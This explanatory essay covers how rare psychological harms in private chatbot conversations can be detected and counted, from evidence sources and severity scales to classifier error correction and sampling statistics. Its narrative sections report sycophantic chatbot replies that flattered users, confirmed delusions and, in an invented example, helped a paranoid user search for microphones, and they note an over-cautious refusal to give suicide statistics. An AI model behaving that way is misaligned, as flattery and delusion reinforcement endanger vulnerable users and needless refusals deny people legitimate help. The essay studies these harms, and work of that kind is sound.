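# Detecting rare serious harms in private chatbot conversations

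## Serious harms in private chats, and who can see them

A small share of conversations with chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude appears to do serious psychological harm. In these conversations, the chatbot's replies confirm a paranoid belief, encourage a suicidal person, or crowd out every other relationship a lonely person has. Nobody knows exactly how often this happens, because the conversations are private, the harmful ones are rare, and the people best placed to notice the harm usually cannot read the chat.

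ChatGPT is the most widely used of these services. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, although Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that the company's published method can count one person twice, for example if they have two accounts. By July 2025, users were already sending 18 billion messages a week, according to the review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* cites an October 2025 survey in which over a third of UK adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health. It also cites OpenAI's own estimate that 0.07% of weekly users, then about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania.

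### The harms

In psychiatry, a delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite the evidence against it. Delusion reinforcement happens when a chatbot confirms such a belief or builds on it, for example by treating a string of coincidences as proof of a plot. Encouragement of self-harm or suicide includes replies that endorse the idea, help with the means or discourage the user from telling anyone. Harmful dependence develops more slowly, as the user relies on the chatbot for company or comfort until they lose contact with other people and find it hard to stop.

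Journalists often use the informal term "AI psychosis" for psychotic symptoms that emerge or worsen in connection with chatbot use. The viewpoint article *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* uses it only as a descriptive label and does not propose a new diagnosis.

Research on the three harms is uneven. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found 119 relevant articles, of which 36 dealt mainly with dependence and only seven with AI psychosis. They also noted that earlier reviews mostly examined chatbots that clinicians had deployed as treatment tools, under supervision, while the worst reported outcomes come from people using general-purpose chatbots on their own.

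### Why the harm stays hidden

Anyone who reads a post on a social network can report it, but the user is the only reader of a private chat, so nobody else is there to object when the replies go wrong. The company keeps the log, and outside researchers can sample it only if the company agrees or users share their own copies.

The company also hasn't read most of the logs it holds. Users send billions of messages a week, far more than staff can read, so the company relies on software and aggregate counts, which pick up what someone thought to measure.

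The user may be the last person to see a problem. Someone with a delusion can feel understood at last when a chatbot agrees with them, so they see no fault to report. A doctor may not examine the patient until weeks after the chats began, and learns of them only if the patient or a relative brings them up.

Researchers can get around some of this by writing test messages. *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *JAMA Psychiatry* in which popular chatbots tended to give inappropriate or unhelpful replies to messages containing signs of psychosis. Tests like these show how a chatbot responds to a given message, but not how many real users send such messages or what happens to those users afterwards.

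### How the concern arose

Concern that chatbots could be risky for people prone to delusions predates any confirmed case. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, had what he calls a gut feeling about this risk when he tried ChatGPT soon after its release, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He published the idea in August 2023 as an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. In *ChatGPT psychosis?*, Dolan (2025) summarises his argument that the tension between feeling one is talking to a living being and knowing it is a machine might tip a predisposed person into psychosis, especially if the replies go along with far-fetched ideas. Østergaard illustrated the argument with imagined patients, including one who believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot and another who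 believed he had worked out with ChatGPT how to save the planet's climate. He had no real patients to describe, and in *Chatbots and delusions* (2025) he concedes that the concern was speculation at the time.

A mistake at OpenAI made this look less speculative. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was markedly sycophantic: it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and acknowledged a possible risk to mental health.

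Training was part of the cause. OpenAI has a model write replies, scores them with reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

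The checks before release did not stop it. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users approved. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday 28 April they began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

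Three days is quick, but this change affected how the model answered everybody, and it was big enough for many users to speak up about it. A harm that affects one user in several thousand would hardly change the same totals. The approval ratings are more worrying because they were misleading. A user who enjoys having a false belief confirmed counts as satisfied. OpenAI also admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

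Press reports followed within weeks. *The New York Times* described Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had asked ChatGPT about the theory that reality is a simulation. In Dolan's retelling, the replies called him "one of the Breakers", encouraged him to stop taking his medication and promised that he could fly if he believed it completely. Torres was spending up to 16 hours a day in the chat before he realised something was wrong. In August *The Wall Street Journal* reported on a 56-year-old man with a history of mental illness. ChatGPT appears to have confirmed his paranoid beliefs, and the case ended fatally. Families began to sue, some over suicides.

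Østergaard was meanwhile hearing from chatbot users and, especially, from their relatives. He returned to the subject in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases* (2025). Monthly views of his 2023 editorial had risen from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. Those views measure attention, and a count of emails or newspaper stories cannot show whether cases became more common that spring or people read the news and recognised something they had already seen at home. Diel and colleagues treat the press reports and lawsuits as neither representative of users in general nor proof of cause. Østergaard is quite certain that chatbots can cause delusions, but told his university that "my personal opinion is quite uninteresting" until somebody tests it.

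In the mechanism he proposes, a user offers a slightly odd idea, the chatbot supports it, the user comes back with a somewhat odder one, and after many rounds the belief has lost touch with reality. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, call this an amplification spiral and say that, besides sycophancy, it involves chatbots mirroring the user's language and tailoring what they write to the person. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, put more weight on the user's existing vulnerability and way of using the chatbot, and call their account provisional. If any of this is right, the harm develops over the course of the conversation, and a single reply read on its own may look harmless.

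### Sorting conversations by machine

In *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard also reports an informal experiment. He opened a free ChatGPT account and posed as a man in a state of at least hypomania, a milder form of mania with high mood and racing ideas. ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him draft a flirtatious message to a waitress he had met at a family dinner, and a pitch for a cryptocurrency tied to the movements of the planets. He then stopped pretending and asked whether ChatGPT could identify the problem. It gave a competent list of risks, starting with the reinforcement of grandiose thinking. Østergaard grants that this was one conversation and that he may have led the chatbot on. Still, it could describe the problem when asked, and he wondered whether such a check could run unprompted.

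Companies run checks of roughly this kind. A classifier is a program, now often a language model with written instructions, that sorts messages or conversations into categories such as "possible delusion" and "nothing of concern". A made-up example helps explain the terms used to judge one. Suppose 1,000 conversations include 10 cases, or instances of the harm. The prevalence, the share of conversations that are cases, is then 1%. Suppose the classifier marks 28 conversations, of which 8 are cases and 20 are harmless.

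- Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier finds, here eight out of 10.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it marks by mistake, here 20 out of 990, or about 2%.
- Precision is the share of marked conversations that are real cases, here eight out of 28.

If 1% of conversations are harmful, and a program finds most of them while wrongly flagging only one in 50 harmless conversations, most of the conversations it flags will still be harmless. Real harms are much rarer than 1%, so the share of flagged conversations that are harmless would be even larger.

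### Five kinds of evidence

Knowledge of these harms comes from five places, and different people hold the records in each.

In usage analytics, a company studies very large numbers of conversations and releases only totals and group summaries. The company also holds the flags that classifiers produce on live conversations, which can trigger a response such as a crisis message or a human review. Users and families report harms to companies, journalists, support groups and researchers, sometimes with screenshots or a full transcript. Clinical evidence comes from hospitals, in case descriptions that doctors publish and health records that researchers can search. A Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients. In lawsuits, discovery requires each side to give the other relevant records, which can include chat logs and internal company documents.

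These sources would record the same events differently, as an invented example shows. Nora is 34, lives alone and keeps the accounts for a dental practice. One Monday she asks ChatGPT why the same grey van keeps parking outside her building, and gets a sensible answer about tradesmen and neighbours. By the fifth day she is typing in number plates, and ChatGPT praises her eye for detail and offers to put the sightings in a table. In the second week she writes that the van turns up whenever she has talked about it near her phone. ChatGPT calls this a pattern worth taking seriously, and she gives the reply a thumbs-up. On day 19 she asks how to search a flat for microphones and mentions that she has barely slept since the weekend. ChatGPT gives her room-by-room instructions. Two days later her sister Ida lets herself in, finds the router in the freezer and drives Nora to a psychiatric emergency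 department.

Nora might have fallen ill even without a chatbot. People with psychosis have built delusions like hers around the technology of their day for over a century, and the review *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes patients who believed their smartphones were reading their thoughts.

OpenAI's servers store all three weeks of Nora's chats word for word, at least until she deletes them. But the company's usage analytics would probably put them in a large group about home security or parking, along with chats from people who have ordinary worries about burglars. A summary by topic wouldn't show that one person's questions grew stranger from week to week.

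A classifier has a better chance, depending on how much it reads. Read individually, almost all of Nora's messages could come from a woman with a real stalker. The day 19 message, which mentions microphones and lost sleep, is the most likely to be flagged. A classifier that read all three weeks together would have far more evidence. One that looks only for suicide risk would correctly flag nothing, since Nora never mentions suicide.

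Nora files no complaint, and her thumbs-up counts in the chatbot's favour. Ida has a photograph of the screen from the last evening, which she could send to OpenAI or a reporter. It shows the messages about the microphones but not the two weeks of encouragement that came before. Ida could get those earlier messages only if Nora opened her account and exported the history.

The hospital's notes describe a patient with persecutory delusions and poor sleep. They mention ChatGPT only if Nora or Ida brings it up and the doctor thinks it worth writing down. Otherwise, a researcher who later searches the records for chatbots will miss her case. OpenAI's log stops on day 21, as it would if she had lost interest or bought a new phone. Neither organization has a routine way to match OpenAI's record of the conversation with the hospital's record of the outcome.

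The courts have no record of Nora's case. If she had died, her family might have sued, and their lawyers could then have obtained the whole chat log through discovery. But she goes home after five weeks, returns to work in the spring and doesn't want to sue anybody.

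## What counts as a case of harm

Whether Nora counts as a case depends on what is being counted. A headline about chatbot harm may refer to a user in distress, a bad reply from the model, or a person who ends up worse off. Nora's story has all three, but each can happen without the others, and most published figures measure only one.

### Distress, bad replies and worse outcomes

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure measures distress, and it includes people whom ChatGPT answered well and people who were ill before they started using it. The same post gives an example of the reply OpenAI wants. A frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT says kindly but plainly that no aircraft can do that, offers some calming exercises, and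 asks whether the user would talk to a friend or a doctor. The user is in distress, but the reply is sound and nothing suggests that the chat made them worse.

Bad replies also reach people who are well. Østergaard was pretending to be hypomanic when ChatGPT helped him with his cryptocurrency pitch. Other replies are bad because they are too cautious. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a comparison by the research organisation RAND in which Gemini did not directly answer when asked how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. That reply would be useless to a student writing an essay, but it would be unlikely to endanger them.

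People can also get worse when the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) points to compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people. For example, a man might love the first month of designing a board game with a chatbot and get decent advice in every reply, but stay up until four every morning, stop seeing his friends and eventually lose his job.

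In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) score chatbot replies for eight risky behaviours instead of trying to identify harm from the text. These behaviours include claiming to have emotions, promising to agree with the user whatever happens, and presenting the chatbot as better than human company. They don't treat a single detection as evidence of harm, because the effect depends on who is reading and how often the behaviour occurs.

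### From none to severe

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, built three severity scales for conversations with Claude, each with four levels. The scales cover how a chatbot could lead people into false beliefs, into moral judgements that aren't really their own, or into actions that don't fit their values. This scope is broader than mental health, but the scale for false beliefs, which they call reality distortion, comes closest to delusion reinforcement.

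| Level | What the chatbot does | Example from the rating guide |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects mistakes | Tells a user with headaches that a brain tumour is an unlikely cause and recommends a doctor |
| Mild | Flatters, or lets a doubtful claim pass | Says there has been "a lot of debate" about whether 5G towers cause COVID |
| Moderate | Validates a questionable belief or leaves a serious misperception alone | Tells a user that a neighbour could well be spying through the television |
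| Severe | Confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | Confirms over 40 messages that a user's dead mother is sending instructions |

The rating also depends on how often the problem occurs, how confident the chatbot sounds, what is at stake and whether the user pushes back. One confident reply about a medical decision can be rated moderate, while many hedged replies about trivial matters can stay mild. Nora's chats would probably reach moderate in the second week, when ChatGPT called the van's movements a pattern worth taking seriously.

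"Severe" here describes the conversation, and the user may be unhurt. The scales for moral judgements and actions also depend largely on what the user does. For example, a user saying "I only trust your ethical guidance" counts as severe. A total across the three scales therefore mixes the chatbot's conduct with the user's. Distress has a separate scale, called vulnerability, where even passive suicidal thoughts count as severe.

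The ratings for beliefs, judgements and actions all concern potential harm, meaning what a conversation could do to someone. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor, who controls prescriptions and shapes how patients understand their illness, and so has the power to mislead them whether or not they ever do. Harm becomes "actualised" when the user adopts a false belief, takes on a judgement that isn't theirs, or acts against their own values.

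The classifier records actualised harm only when the chat contains explicit evidence of it. "That makes sense" is too weak, but "I'm convinced now" is enough if the belief is false. For actions, the user must also express regret or recognise that the act didn't reflect their own judgement. For example, some users sent romantic or family messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

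A lack of expressed regret is weak evidence that a user was unharmed. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they would miss a user who regretted a message a month later, or who told a sister instead of the chatbot. A person who still holds a false belief has nothing to regret yet, and most users who had visibly adopted false beliefs expressed continued belief. We would therefore expect no regret from a user who is fine or from one who is deep in a delusion. The study found no actualised distortion of moral judgements, but it counted a case only if the user adopted a value from the chatbot and then disowned it in the same conversation.

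A positive finding can also be wrong. To count as harm, the belief has to be false, but the classifier's only input is the chat, so it can't check whether somebody really is parked outside Nora's building.

### Four roles for the chatbot

When a person becomes psychotic, the chatbot's role still has to be established. Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous proposed a typology of four such roles in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, explains the typology in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) and complains that people now apply the label "AI psychosis" whenever AI is involved in any way.

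- **Catalyst:** the chatbot triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness.
- **Amplifier:** the chatbot makes an existing illness worse. Torous imagines a patient who is managing well until a romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night and away from other people.
- **Coauthor:** the user and the chatbot develop a harmful story together, and it encourages the user to act. In 2021 a British teenager broke into Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had reinforced his claim to be an assassin.
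- **Object:** the delusion is about the chatbot. A person developing schizophrenia may decide that it has supernatural powers, and would probably still become ill if someone took it away.

Torous thinks true catalysts are very rare and hard to prove. He still wants doctors to ask whether the chatbot was the catalyst, instead of whether a case is "AI psychosis".

The roles overlap because they are based on different facts. Catalyst and amplifier depend on the patient's medical history, coauthor on what happened in the chat, and object on what the delusion is about. If a man with schizophrenia spent weeks planning with a chatbot how to free the god trapped inside it, the chatbot would fit three roles: amplifier, coauthor and object.

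The line between catalyst and amplifier also depends on how the terms are defined. Torous reserves "amplifier" for patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, applied the typology to patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and required only that symptoms were already present. Their totals imply that at least seven of their amplifier patients were in a first psychotic episode. If Nora had no psychiatric history but was already suspicious when she first typed in a number plate, she would be an amplifier case under the Vanderbilt definition but not under Torous's. Olisaeloka and colleagues add that early, unrecognised symptoms may drive heavy chatbot use, so people in some apparent catalyst cases may already have been becoming ill.

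### Hard cases

**Fiction and role-play.** Sharma and colleagues exclude role-play if the user knows that it is role-play. This is sensible, because otherwise a chat in which a novelist drafts a paranoid narrator would count as a case. But *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which analyses real delusional conversations, reports that some appeared to begin as role-play or fiction and gradually turned into sincere belief. Someone who read only the first 50 messages of such a chat would exclude it, even if the last 50 would be rated severe.

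**Religious belief.** If psychiatrists counted every belief held firmly against contrary evidence as a delusion, much ordinary faith would qualify, so they usually also consider whether the person's community shares the belief. Sharma and colleagues look at how the user treats the belief. By their rule, drawing tarot cards to reflect on a decision is fine, but a chatbot that tells someone their birth chart rules out a medicine is distorting reality. The rule works well when the belief affects whether someone takes a medicine, but it helps less when a woman writes that God answered her while she prayed last night, particularly if she never mentions her church.

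**Dark humour.** Nearly any human reader would recognise "Kill me now, the printer's jammed again" as a joke, but a classifier that took it literally could move the conversation from the bottom of the vulnerability scale to the top. A classifier that ignored every joke would miss some people who mention real suicidal thoughts that way. Morrin and colleagues warn that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

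**A suicidal user who gets a good answer.** This case belongs in a count of users at risk but not in a count of bad replies. Whether the user ends up worse off is unknown. What counts as a good answer is also less obvious than it looks. A chatbot that refuses to continue may pass a simple safety test, but Morrin and colleagues compare this to a psychotherapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult. They cite crisis-line research in which callers often improve during supported contact, though they grant that this research doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful.

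**Harm across chats that each look harmless.** If Nora had opened a new chat every morning, a classifier given one full chat at a time would have only one day's messages to judge. Sharma and colleagues tell their classifier to judge the cumulative effect, but only within a single conversation. Akpinar and colleagues want to add up risky replies over time, which would help with Nora if the replies showed behaviours on their list. It wouldn't help with the man with the board game, whose chats contain no risky replies. For someone like him, Morrin and colleagues would need information from outside the chat, such as how he slept and what he did the next day. They propose asking users to donate transcripts and, with consent, linking these to health records.

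### How far experts agree

Experts often disagree even when they are judging a single reply against a written definition. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies from serious mental health situations for OpenAI. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable or undesirable 71 to 77% of the time.

The percentage of replies on which raters agree overstates their reliability, because some agreement happens by luck. If two clinicians each approved 80% of replies but picked them at random, they would still agree on 68%. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots in the role of counsellor, experts and a language model agreed on roughly 78 to 87% of replies, but kappa was 0.33 to 0.39, conventionally called "fair". OpenAI also describes its clinicians'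 reliability as fair.

More training may not resolve disagreement between raters. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented users, with the same instructions and scoring guide. Inter-rater reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is the usual minimum for acceptable reliability. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some were consistently harsher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described clinical outlooks that placed different emphasis on safety, keeping the person engaged, and cultural context. Averaging their scores might produce a compromise that none of them would defend. A sample of three is too small to show how much psychiatrists disagree in general, but the study shows that careful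 experts can differ for reasons they can explain.

The direction of disagreements between raters strongly affects a count of bad replies. Suppose two clinicians read the same 1,000 replies and agree on 740, or 74%, which is typical of OpenAI's clinicians. The stricter one marks 390 as bad. The more lenient one marks 130, all of which the first also marked, so one count is three times the other. Disagreements can also cancel out. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a language model gave a milder rating to replies that a clinician considered potentially very harmful in 61 of 1,350 comparisons, and made the opposite error in 53. Its total would be close to the clinicians' total even though it disagreed with them about many individual replies.

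The severity scale has been checked less thoroughly. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, and the classifier matched that person's exact level 74% of the time. It came within one level 96% of the time, but a one-level error between moderate and severe can change the number of severe cases. Because only one person labelled the conversations, there is no measure of how often a second person would have agreed.

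Any prevalence estimate based on such labels is therefore uncertain in a way that a larger sample won't fix. Comparisons between models are more reliable. OpenAI's clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from a newer model than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations, an improvement that both a strict and a lenient clinician could notice.

### Messages, conversations, users and patients

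The last choice is what to count. Nora is one person, but she would add a different amount to each kind of total.

| Unit | What Nora adds | What can change the rate when no more people are affected |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Every worrying message, perhaps dozens | One unwell user writes far more |
| Conversation | One long chat, or about 20 short ones | Users start new chats more often |
| User | One in each week that she shows signs | People open second accounts |
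| Patient | One, if her notes mention the chatbot | Doctors start asking about chatbots |

OpenAI published its estimate of 0.07% of weekly users alongside a second one, 0.01% of messages, and both can be true. Suppose 10,000 people send 50 messages each, and seven of those people each write seven worrying messages. That gives 0.07% of users and about 0.01% of messages. If one of the seven sends 500 worrying messages instead, the share of messages rises about elevenfold, but the share of users stays the same.

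Sometimes the definition of a case changes along with the unit being counted. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of users covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while its figure of 0.05% of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The two figures therefore can't be used to calculate how many such messages a suicidal user sends.

Sharma and colleagues counted conversations and found severe reality distortion in fewer than one in a thousand. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) labels individual messages in chats that people donated after reporting harm, so its percentages measure how common a behavior is within those chats, not how common such chats are.

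Bergson and colleagues found 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, or 0.013% of people receiving mental health care at Vanderbilt. They write that this "converges" with OpenAI's figures. The numbers are close but measure different things. The Vanderbilt figure covers more than three years of notes and includes only patients whose clinicians recorded the chatbot use, while OpenAI's figures cover a week of ChatGPT use and include people whose symptoms may have nothing to do with the chatbot.

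## Estimating how often a rare harm occurs

A figure such as 0.07% of weekly users comes from an automated classifier, and when events are this rare, the classifier's false positives can easily outnumber the real cases.

### Why most marked conversations are harmless

Call the true prevalence p, the classifier's recall r and its false-positive rate f. Cases make up a share p of all conversations and the classifier finds a share r of them, so its correct marks amount to rp. It also marks a share f of the harmless remainder, which adds f(1 − p). Precision is the correct marks divided by all marks:

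precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations (p) and a classifier detects 90% of cases (r). In a million conversations, it finds 90 of the 100 cases. If it also flags 1% of harmless conversations (f), it produces 9,999 false positives, so precision is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%. If f is 0.01%, it produces about 100 false positives, and precision rises to about 47%.

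Improving recall barely changes this. If a classifier found all 100 cases with a false-positive rate of 1%, 99% of the conversations it marked would still be false positives. Most marks are false when f is clearly larger than rp. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote to its October 2025 estimates, where it compares its system to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

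Low precision is a serious problem if every mark leads to a crisis message or a human review, but it matters less for counting if the company knows how many of its marks are false.

### OpenAI's October 2025 estimates

OpenAI published rates for three kinds of distress. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* converted them into numbers of people and messages, using figures of about 800 million weekly users and 18 billion weekly messages.

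| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week | Messages a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 9 million |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 5.4 million |

Gizmodo also adds the three groups to get nearly three million people. That total is too high because some users show more than one kind of sign, as OpenAI notes. The published rates are consistent with between 1.2 million and just under three million different people.

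OpenAI describes these estimates as initial and warns that, because the events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the result significantly. It expects the estimates to change as its definitions, methods and users change, and says later figures may not be comparable.

The two columns of rates offer a weak check on each other. Dividing 1.8 million messages by 560,000 people gives about three worrying messages per person, out of the roughly 22 messages an average user sends in a week. If the marks were random errors spread evenly over messages, they would affect roughly 0.2% of users, not 0.07%. So the marks seem to cluster in particular people, as real symptoms would. But a novelist writing a paranoid narrator would also produce a cluster, and so would anyone who writes far more than average.

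Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new prevalence figures. Multiplying 900 million by the old rate of 0.07% gives 630,000 people, but this estimate is correct only if the rate stayed the same.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

If a company knows its classifier's error rates, it can work backwards from the share of items marked, q, to the true prevalence. The marks consist of correct ones and false ones, so q = rp + f(1 − p). Solving for p gives:

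p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models that grade other models' replies. Researchers commonly report the raw share of replies the judge marks, as if the judge were perfect. They show that this share tends to be too high when the thing being counted is rare.

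Here is what the correction does to OpenAI's psychosis figure if 0.07% is the raw share of users marked and recall is 0.8.

| False-positive rate per user per week | True rate | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0875% | 700,000 |
| 0.05% | 0.025% | 200,000 |
| 0.07% | 0 | 0 |

A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.07% would correctly clear 9,993 of every 10,000 unaffected users. That is excellent by most standards, yet the false positives alone could account for the entire published figure. OpenAI published neither r nor f, and did not say whether 0.07% is a raw share or an already corrected one. Its footnote about tolerating false positives makes the first row of the table unlikely, but it published nothing that shows which of the lower rows is closest to correct.

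Measuring f precisely enough takes many human labels. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human-labelled replies give a confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, less than ten percentage points wide. That is precise enough when the answer is near 30%, but not when the rate is below a tenth of a percent. In the middle row of the table, estimating the true rate to within 20% would require human reviewers to label a week of chats from about 1.2 million unaffected users just to measure f. If the reviewers ignored the classifier and read the chats of randomly chosen users instead, they would need only about 380,000 users.

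Newer methods, such as prediction-powered inference, use the human labels differently. Reviewers label a random sample of the data the classifier has processed, and researchers then adjust the classifier's total by the average difference between the human and classifier labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares several estimators of both kinds in simulations, but only at true prevalences of 10% to 90%. If a harm affects one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of a few thousand would probably contain no cases, so the reviewers would learn almost nothing about the classifier's recall.

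There is also some dispute about when a company can reuse old labels. Lee and colleagues argue that the 1978 formula still works if the mix of cases and harmless items changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same within each group. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that when a judge's error rates differ between two models' answers, applying one set of rates to both can make the better model look worse, with apparently high confidence. He measures judge quality by r − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When the model Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, it scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's.

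Checking r − f before trusting a corrected estimate, as Fiedler recommends, isn't enough for rare harms. The classifier in the middle row of the table has an r − f of almost 0.8, higher than any judge in Fiedler's case study, but its uncorrected estimate is nearly three times the true rate.

His warning about comparisons applies to chatbots. Suppose a new model mentions a crisis line in every reply and the automated grader tends to rate such replies favorably. The grader's error rates would then differ between the old model and the new one, and some of the measured improvement would come from the grader's errors.

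### Reading a sample

A company could avoid the classifier's errors by having people read randomly chosen conversations. Suppose they read n conversations and find no cases. If the true prevalence is p, the chance of that is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when np is about 3. So a sample with no cases shows, with 95% confidence, that the prevalence is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

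The rule helps reviewers avoid false reassurance when they find no cases. Finding nothing in 1,000 conversations is compatible with a prevalence of up to 0.3%, several times higher than OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to read 30,000 conversations and find nothing. Similarly, to show that a classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.01%, they would have to test it on 30,000 harmless conversations and find no mistakes.

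Estimating a rate takes far more reading than setting an upper bound on it. If a harm has prevalence p, a random sample of n conversations contains np cases on average, and the count typically varies by about √(np). The 95% margin of error, as a fraction of the estimate, is therefore about 1.96/√(np). For a margin of 20%, np must be about 96, so at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 the reviewers need about 960,000 conversations. Reading them at five minutes each would take one person about 44 years of full-time work.

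The usual way to reduce the number of conversations reviewers must read is to oversample suspicious ones and then correct the estimate for the oversampling. The classifier from the first example, with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1%, marks about 1% of all conversations. Reviewers read 37,000 of the marked conversations and find 330 cases, then read 124,000 unmarked ones and find one case.

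The researchers multiply the rate in each group by that group's share of all conversations. The marked group contributes 0.009% and the unmarked group 0.0008%, for a total of 0.0098%, close to the true 0.01%. The margin of error is still roughly 20%, but the reviewers have done a sixth of the reading. Adding up the two groups without this weighting would give 331 cases in 161,000 conversations, or 0.2%, which is about 20 times too high.

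The split between the groups follows a rule called Neyman allocation, which assigns reading to each group in proportion to its size multiplied by how much its labels vary. In this example, the marked 1% of conversations gets 23% of the reading. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) lists an approximate version of the rule among several recent methods for testing language models with fewer samples.

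A classifier with 0.9% precision is too imprecise for sending alerts, but it works well for this estimate. Missed cases affect the estimate more than false marks do, because the single case in the unmarked group counts for as much as 29 cases in the marked group. Finding two or none would noticeably change the result. If the classifier's recall were 0.99 with the same false-positive rate, the reviewers would need only about 38,000 conversations. A classifier is likely to miss chats like Nora's second week, in which each message looks reasonable.

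Reviewers also produce false positives. If they wrongly label one harmless conversation in 10,000 as a case, they double an estimate of 1 in 10,000. Clinicians often disagree about individual replies, so human reviewers may do no better than that.

A chatbot may answer the same message safely most of the time and harmfully on occasion, but a chat log shows only the answer the user happened to get. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a similar method to estimate how often a model would answer a given query harmfully. The researchers draw replies from a second, less safe model that produces harmful answers more often, then reweight the results to match the original model. This could show how often ChatGPT would mishandle Nora's question about microphones, but not how many people ask such questions.

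### From a week to a year

OpenAI's figures for users cover a single week, and converting them into yearly figures requires knowing whether the same people show signs week after week. If 0.07% of users showed signs each week, the yearly figure could range from 0.07%, if they were always the same people, to about 3.6%, or 52 times as high, if they were different people every week.

The true yearly share is presumably between these extremes. For a fixed group of users, it equals 3.64% divided by the average number of weeks in which an affected person shows signs. An average of four weeks would give 0.91%, and an average of 10 would give 0.36%. Because the average could be anywhere from one week to 52, the possible yearly shares span a roughly fifty-fold range, which makes the weekly figure hard to compare with yearly rates of psychosis in the general population.

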